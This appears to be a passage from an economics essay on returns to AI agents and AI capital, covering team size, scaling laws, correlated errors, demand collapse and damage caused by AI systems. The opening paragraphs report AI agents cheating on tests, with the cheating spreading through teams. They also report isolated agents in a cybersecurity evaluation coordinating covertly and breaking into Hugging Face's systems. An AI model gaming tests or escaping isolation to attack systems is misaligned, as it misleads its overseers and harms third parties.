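The number of agents did not by itself cause cheating. When there was nothing to copy, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 in teams of 256 did. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

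Team size matters because one agent's cheating can spread to more agents in a larger team. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of starting to cheat, and cheating then spreads to 30% of the team. A team of ten has about a 10% chance that at least one agent starts cheating, so it loses about 3% of its work on average. A team of 256 has a 92% chance and loses about 28%. The share lost levels off at 30% in still larger teams, so the total amount of lost work grows faster than team size at first and then in proportion to it. Keeping teams separate would avoid most of this loss.

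Agents may also coordinate well for the wrong purpose. According to Imas and colleagues, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation found a shared store of software and exchanged 70,000 messages through it. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown of coordination, and Clark as evidence that agents can achieve more together than apart. Both readings are reasonable because the agents cooperated effectively on something nobody wanted. Such failures reduce useful output even when γ, measured by what agents can accomplish together, is high.

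### Diminishing returns inside one system

Instead of adding agents, a company can train a better model. Scaling laws describe how the error in a model's predictions falls as developers use more computing power to train it. In their simplest form, the part of the error that training can remove is

error = a × (training compute)^(−b),

where a and b are positive constants. In *Toby Ord on graphs AI companies would prefer you didn't (fully) understand*, Ord says that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power, which he calls "quite bad scaling". This implies that b is about 0.05. Ten times as much computing power then reduces the error by only 11%.

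The economic value of a lower error depends on what people can do with the model. Suppose each copy's output is proportional to error^(−p), so a larger p means accuracy matters more. For output per copy to rise in proportion to training compute, p would have to be about 20. Halving the error would then make each copy about a million times as productive, which is implausible.

But a company trains a model once and can then run many copies. If the copies work on separate tasks, total output is proportional to

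T^(0.05p) × N,

where T is the computing power for training and N is the computing power for running copies. Doubling N alone doubles output. Doubling both multiplies output by 2^(1 + 0.05p), which is more than two for any positive p. With p = 1, it is about 2.07. Training can therefore have severely diminishing returns while computing power as a whole has slightly increasing ones. As with other ideas, every copy benefits from the same improvement.

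The value of p probably varies with how accurate the model already is. Consider a project of 100 steps that fails if any step goes wrong. Halving the chance of a mistake per step from 4% to 2% raises the share of projects that succeed almost eightfold, from 1.7% to 13%. Halving it from 0.5% to 0.25% raises the share only from 61% to 78%. So more accuracy can be extremely valuable when a model is just becoming reliable enough for a job, and worth little after that.

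Imas and colleagues cite expert evaluations in banking, consulting, law and medicine that fit this pattern. Models succeeded on 67% of self-contained tasks but only 24% of workflows with many steps. They also cite research finding that chatbots have barely changed total earnings or hours worked, though that research mostly predates agents. These results link reliability to useful work, but they don't give a value for p.

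In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, one participant considers valuing a task by the wages a person would earn for doing it. Being able to do a task twice as long would then be worth twice as much, which wouldn't justify more than twice the computing cost. The participant finds this simplification implausible and asks whether there is evidence of how a model's value changes with its abilities. The answer could differ between a model that only works faster and one that can do a job no earlier model could finish.

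### How AI copies differ from human staff

Copies of an AI system have advantages and disadvantages compared with a human workforce. Several of these affect a team differently from the economy as a whole.

| Feature of AI copies | Effect on returns within a team | Effect on returns across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical skills | lowers them, because copies don't complement one another | raises them, because experts never run out |
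| Fast communication | raises them | raises them, if firms can also deal with one another more cheaply |
| Shared mistakes | lowers them when copies check or vote on the same work | may cause many failures at once |
| Improvements that every copy can use | raises them | raises them |

Human teams gain a lot from combining different skills. In the example by Imas and colleagues, coders working alone and writers working alone each have a competence of 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of both has a competence of 5. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026) reports that the DeepMind researchers also tested 100 people in six subjects, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs. Copies of one model can't gain this way, though a firm could combine different models.

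A firm can add another equally good AI coder for the price of the computing power, without taking one from another firm, and this matters more for growth.

*What fully automated firms will look like* emphasises other advantages of being digital, such as merging what separate copies have learned. Imas and colleagues add that copies could pass on a complete record of their work, whereas people have to summarise. But today's agents mostly exchange text, which Kim and colleagues point out sets a minimum time and cost for communication. Faster communication could therefore raise γ more in the future than it has so far.

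Shared mistakes are harder to remove, and copies trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how many of N agents contribute independent evidence. In its scaling law, that number either keeps growing with N or approaches a ceiling, depending on an exponent estimated from a small trial.

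The usual formula for averaging correlated estimates shows how low such a ceiling can be. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is 0.2, the number of independent opinions is

N/[1 + 0.2(N − 1)].

Ten agents are then worth 3.6 independent ones, a hundred are worth 4.8, and no number of agents is worth more than five. This limits how much reliability a company can gain by asking more copies the same question, but not how much those copies can produce on separate tasks, although a shared flaw could disrupt all of those tasks at once.

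## Whether more AI capital always means more output

Copies of an AI system that make the same mistakes may add almost nothing to a team's output, but they don't have to reduce it, because their owner can switch them off. Economists make the same argument about capital in general. A firm with more machines than it can use leaves some idle, so extra capital never lowers output.

Extra capital doesn't always raise output. A data centre with 14 megawatts of power can run about 10,000 H100 chips. If it can't get more power, another chip adds nothing. The same is true of an extra machine in Solow's fixed-proportions economy when no workers are left to run it. In both cases F_K, the extra output from one more unit of capital, is zero, whereas Stiefenhofer's theorem on minimum viable scale assumes that output always rises with AI capital.

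Maintaining surplus machines also uses up output. If 5% of them wear out each year whether or not they run, replacing the losses from 100 surplus units takes 5 units of output a year. More generally, extra capital lowers output net of depreciation whenever F_K is below the depreciation rate. This eventually happens in any economy where F_K tends to zero as capital grows.

Output can also rise with every added machine and still have a limit, as it does in the task model when the human share of tasks stays fixed. A positive marginal product of capital, F_K, is therefore not enough for unlimited growth.

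The argument about idle machines also wrongly assumes that owners want as much output as possible. Owners want profit, and a firm can sometimes earn more by producing less.

### A firm that earns more and produces less

Barkan (2024), in *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?*, describes an economy in which one firm is the only seller and the only employer. The firm has 50 units of capital. K units of capital and L workers together produce 3.09√(KL), while each unit of capital used without workers produces A. (Barkan gives the constant as 3.01, but the paper's other assumptions imply about 3.09.) Nobody works for a wage below 2, and the firm must raise everyone's wage to attract more workers.

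As AI improves, A rises. The table shows what the firm then does to maximize profit. Profit is calculated before subtracting the rent on capital, which stays the same.

| Output per unit of capital without workers, A | Workers | Output | Wage bill | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 21 | 100 | 46 | 54 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 76 | 20 | 56 |
| 1.2 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

At A = 1.2, employing a worker and moving some capital back to the old method would add only 1.99 to output, less than the lowest wage anyone accepts, so the firm dismisses everyone. Output falls by 40%, but profit rises because the firm no longer pays wages. Output doesn't recover until A reaches 2.

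Output falls in Barkan's model because capital is fixed and people stop working when the wage drops below 2. Barkan treats the lack of competition as the key feature, but output would still fall, from about 108 to 60 by the time A reached 1.2, if many firms with the same technologies competed for workers. Market power makes the fall come sooner. At A = 1.1, output is about 76 without competition and would be about 97 with it. The loss is smaller than it looks if the people who stop working have something better to do with their time, but it is a disaster for them if wages are their only income, as Barkan assumes.

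In the model, better AI can lower output, but adding capital still raises it. Each extra unit of capital adds 1.2 to output after the switch, so about 33 more units would bring output back to 100. Barkan leaves out capital accumulation because technology may change faster than people can build capital, but worries that a slump could cause a financial crisis and stop AI from improving.

Barkan also suggests making the firm pay to support the workers it displaces. If those payments equalled their old wages, dismissing them would save the firm nothing, and it would automate only where that raised output.

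### When nobody buys the output

Output can also fall because too few people can afford it. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas (2026) imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have no income, so the island sells 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

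Imas then gives a numerical version in which firms produce only what people buy. Some spending, the baseline, doesn't depend on income. Output is

baseline spending/(1 − share of each extra dollar of income that people spend).

Before automation, labour receives 60% of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20 cents, so the average is 62 cents. With baseline spending of 38, output is 38/0.38, or 100. Automation then cuts labour's share to 5%, which lowers the average to 23.5 cents. Cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to 40, so output drops to 40/0.765, or about 52.

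This result holds only if people want little more than they already have. Output wouldn't fall if lower prices and new products doubled baseline spending to about 77, or if owners spent 58 cents of each extra dollar.

Imas illustrates satiation with artificial light, which became about 40,000 times cheaper between 1800 and the 1990s without a matching rise in use. A reader replied that use per person had still risen about 13,000-fold. Imas concludes that AI probably won't make growth negative, because people keep finding new things to want, labour's share of income would have to fall very far before growth turned negative, and governments would respond.

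Stiefenhofer makes a stronger claim, that without redistribution demand falls to zero as AI capital grows. But wages don't vanish in Stiefenhofer's model, as an earlier section showed. Even if they did, demand wouldn't have to fall to zero. Stiefenhofer argues that owners' spending becomes small relative to output and then concludes that it becomes zero, which doesn't follow. If owners always spend 5% of their income, their spending grows as fast as their income, from 5 when income is 100 to 500 when it is 10,000.

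The model also leaves investment out of demand, even though people in it spend part of output on AI research, which is a form of demand. It defines demand as a fraction of income and requires output to be no larger than demand. With constant returns and competitive markets, income equals output, so no positive level of output could meet that requirement, even before AI arrives.

### Owners' investment as demand

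If owners spend the money they don't consume on building data centres and robot factories, output need not fall, no matter how little workers can buy. Imas accepts this, but calculates that after the fall in labour's share, investment would have to rise from 15% of output to over 50% to keep output at 100. Otherwise, output would drop to about 37. He calls such a rise in investment unrealistic unless there are many more profitable investments.

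An economy where machines can do all the work might still offer profitable investments. In Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, for example, households choose to save more than half of output, and this saving pays for rapid growth. The same saving could cause a slump if capital no longer earned a good return. Demand collapse is therefore most plausible when returns to capital have already diminished. It is less plausible in an AK economy, where output grows in proportion to capital, unless owners want neither more goods nor more wealth.

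Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) argues more broadly that demand would hold up, because new products encourage spending, falling prices make people's savings worth more, and every sale is somebody's income. The post adds that owners can't earn billions from selling vast quantities of goods unless most people can afford them. That doesn't follow, because owners and their firms could buy the output from one another, and their investment can prevent a slump even if displaced workers get nothing from it.

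Falling prices can also keep output up when spending drops. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models competing firms that replace workers who are also their customers. Each firm keeps all the savings from automating but bears only part of the lost sales. With the paper's illustrative numbers, firms in a highly competitive market automate twice as much as would maximize their joint profits.

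This lowers profits, but in the basic model it doesn't lower output. AI does each task as well as a person, firms sell everything they make, and the price falls to match what people can spend. The model also assumes owners spend nothing on the industry's products, and the problem shrinks when Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax that assumption.

Output falls if wages and prices adjust slowly and interest rates don't compensate. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, Fornaro and Wolf (2026) give an example in which automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and the economy's potential output by 10%. If the central bank holds the inflation-adjusted interest rate fixed, actual output falls by about 7% by their formula. This happens because workers have less to spend, and firms that expect weak sales don't build the extra capital.

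If the central bank instead keeps everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Investment rises first, and workers' consumption falls before ending up higher than it started. But real wages have to fall at first, and if employers can't easily cut pay, they fall through inflation, which the central bank also wants to avoid. Later, weak consumption lowers the interest rate needed for full employment. In a version of the model where safe bonds initially yield 0.5%, that rate drops below zero. The central bank can't cut its own rate that far, so output stays below potential.

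The reply that investment will replace consumption therefore fails when investment isn't profitable enough at any interest rate the central bank can reach. In that case, Fornaro and Wolf recommend that governments subsidize employment, which raises workers' incomes and lowers firms' costs. They don't predict a slump, and their model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up research, which could make investment more attractive.

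### When automation reduces saving

In those models, owners risk saving more than the economy can invest. Automation could also lower output by leaving people with too little to save. Seth Benzell and co-authors study this second possibility in *Robots Are Us*, which Imas summarizes.

In the model, people work when young and live off their savings when old. Some of the young write code, which works together with physical capital. When code starts to last longer, programmers' work becomes more valuable, wages rise and people save more. But as old code accumulates, it competes with new programmers and wages fall. The young can save only out of wages, so they buy less physical capital.

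In one simulation, the young save little and the share of code that survives from one period to the next rises from zero to 0.7. National income rises by 7.8% at first, but ends up 4.2% below where it began. The physical capital stock falls by 65% and wages by 25%. With a much higher saving rate, the same rise in code survival leaves people permanently better off.

Of the models in this section, this one comes closest to showing that more AI capital can lower output, since code is a kind of AI capital. But more code would still raise output if the amount of physical capital stayed the same, and output falls only because people build less physical capital.

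In a related model, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, find that for some parameter values small gains in robot productivity make later generations worse off, while large gains make them better off. Harm is more likely when people save little. By contrast, in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, where people also save for old age, output and wages rise because AI makes workers more productive unless it replaces them very easily.

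The answer depends mainly on who owns the capital. Benzell and co-authors assume that the old own it and spend it before they die. But the richest 10% of Americans own most of the country's capital, and Fornaro and Wolf cite evidence that the rich save an increasing share of their income as it rises. This makes a shortage of saving less likely than a shortage of spending, at least in the United States. Each period in the Benzell model lasts 30 to 40 years, which leaves time for governments to respond.

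Imas suggests that both problems could be eased by a public investment fund that pays everyone dividends from shares they can't sell. People would have income to spend, and the fund would keep investing.

### Output and measured GDP

A fall in GDP wouldn't always mean the economy was producing less. Suppose a customer who used to pay $100 for a translation gets an equally good one from an AI system for $1. If statisticians treat the two as the same service at a lower price, output adjusted for prices is unchanged. If they treat the AI translation as a different product, they may record most of the $99 fall in spending as lost output.

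Spending figures alone could greatly understate growth in AI output. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* cites estimates by Korinek and McKelvey that American spending on AI computing grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. At those rates, each dollar of computing produced nearly nine times as much as it had a year earlier.

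GDP can also make extra capital look more useful than it is, because it counts the replacement of worn-out equipment as output. If $1 trillion of equipment adds $80 billion a year to GDP but $100 billion of it wears out each year, output after subtracting wear falls by $20 billion. GDP also counts repairs after an accident or attack as output, without subtracting the property destroyed.

### Damage caused by AI systems

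Such damage is the most direct way for more AI capital to lower net output. Moll and Imas, for instance, list the absence of destructive cyber incidents as one of their conditions for double-digit growth. Switching off harmful systems would prevent the loss, but an owner has little reason to do so if other people bear most of the damage.

Suppose each unit of AI capital produces 0.4 units of output a year, and total damage is 0.001K². Damage might grow this quickly if doubling the number of AI systems doubled both the possible attackers and the possible targets. Output after damage is

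0.4K − 0.001K²,

which peaks at 40 when there are 200 units of capital. Beyond that point, each added unit destroys more than it produces.

Owners would keep adding capital anyway if the damage fell evenly on all of them. Each unit would earn 0.4 − 0.001K, which covers wear of 0.05 until there are 350 units. Output after damage would then be only 17.5, just enough to replace worn-out capital. If owners had to pay for all the damage caused by each unit they added, they would stop at 175 units, leaving 30.6 units of output each year after damage and wear.

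Nobody knows whether damage would grow faster than capital. More AI systems also means more systems that can find flaws and stop attacks, so damage might only grow in proportion to output. If damage took a quarter of what each unit of capital produced, more capital would still always add output. With the usual saving and depreciation rates, growth would be 2.5% a year instead of 5%.
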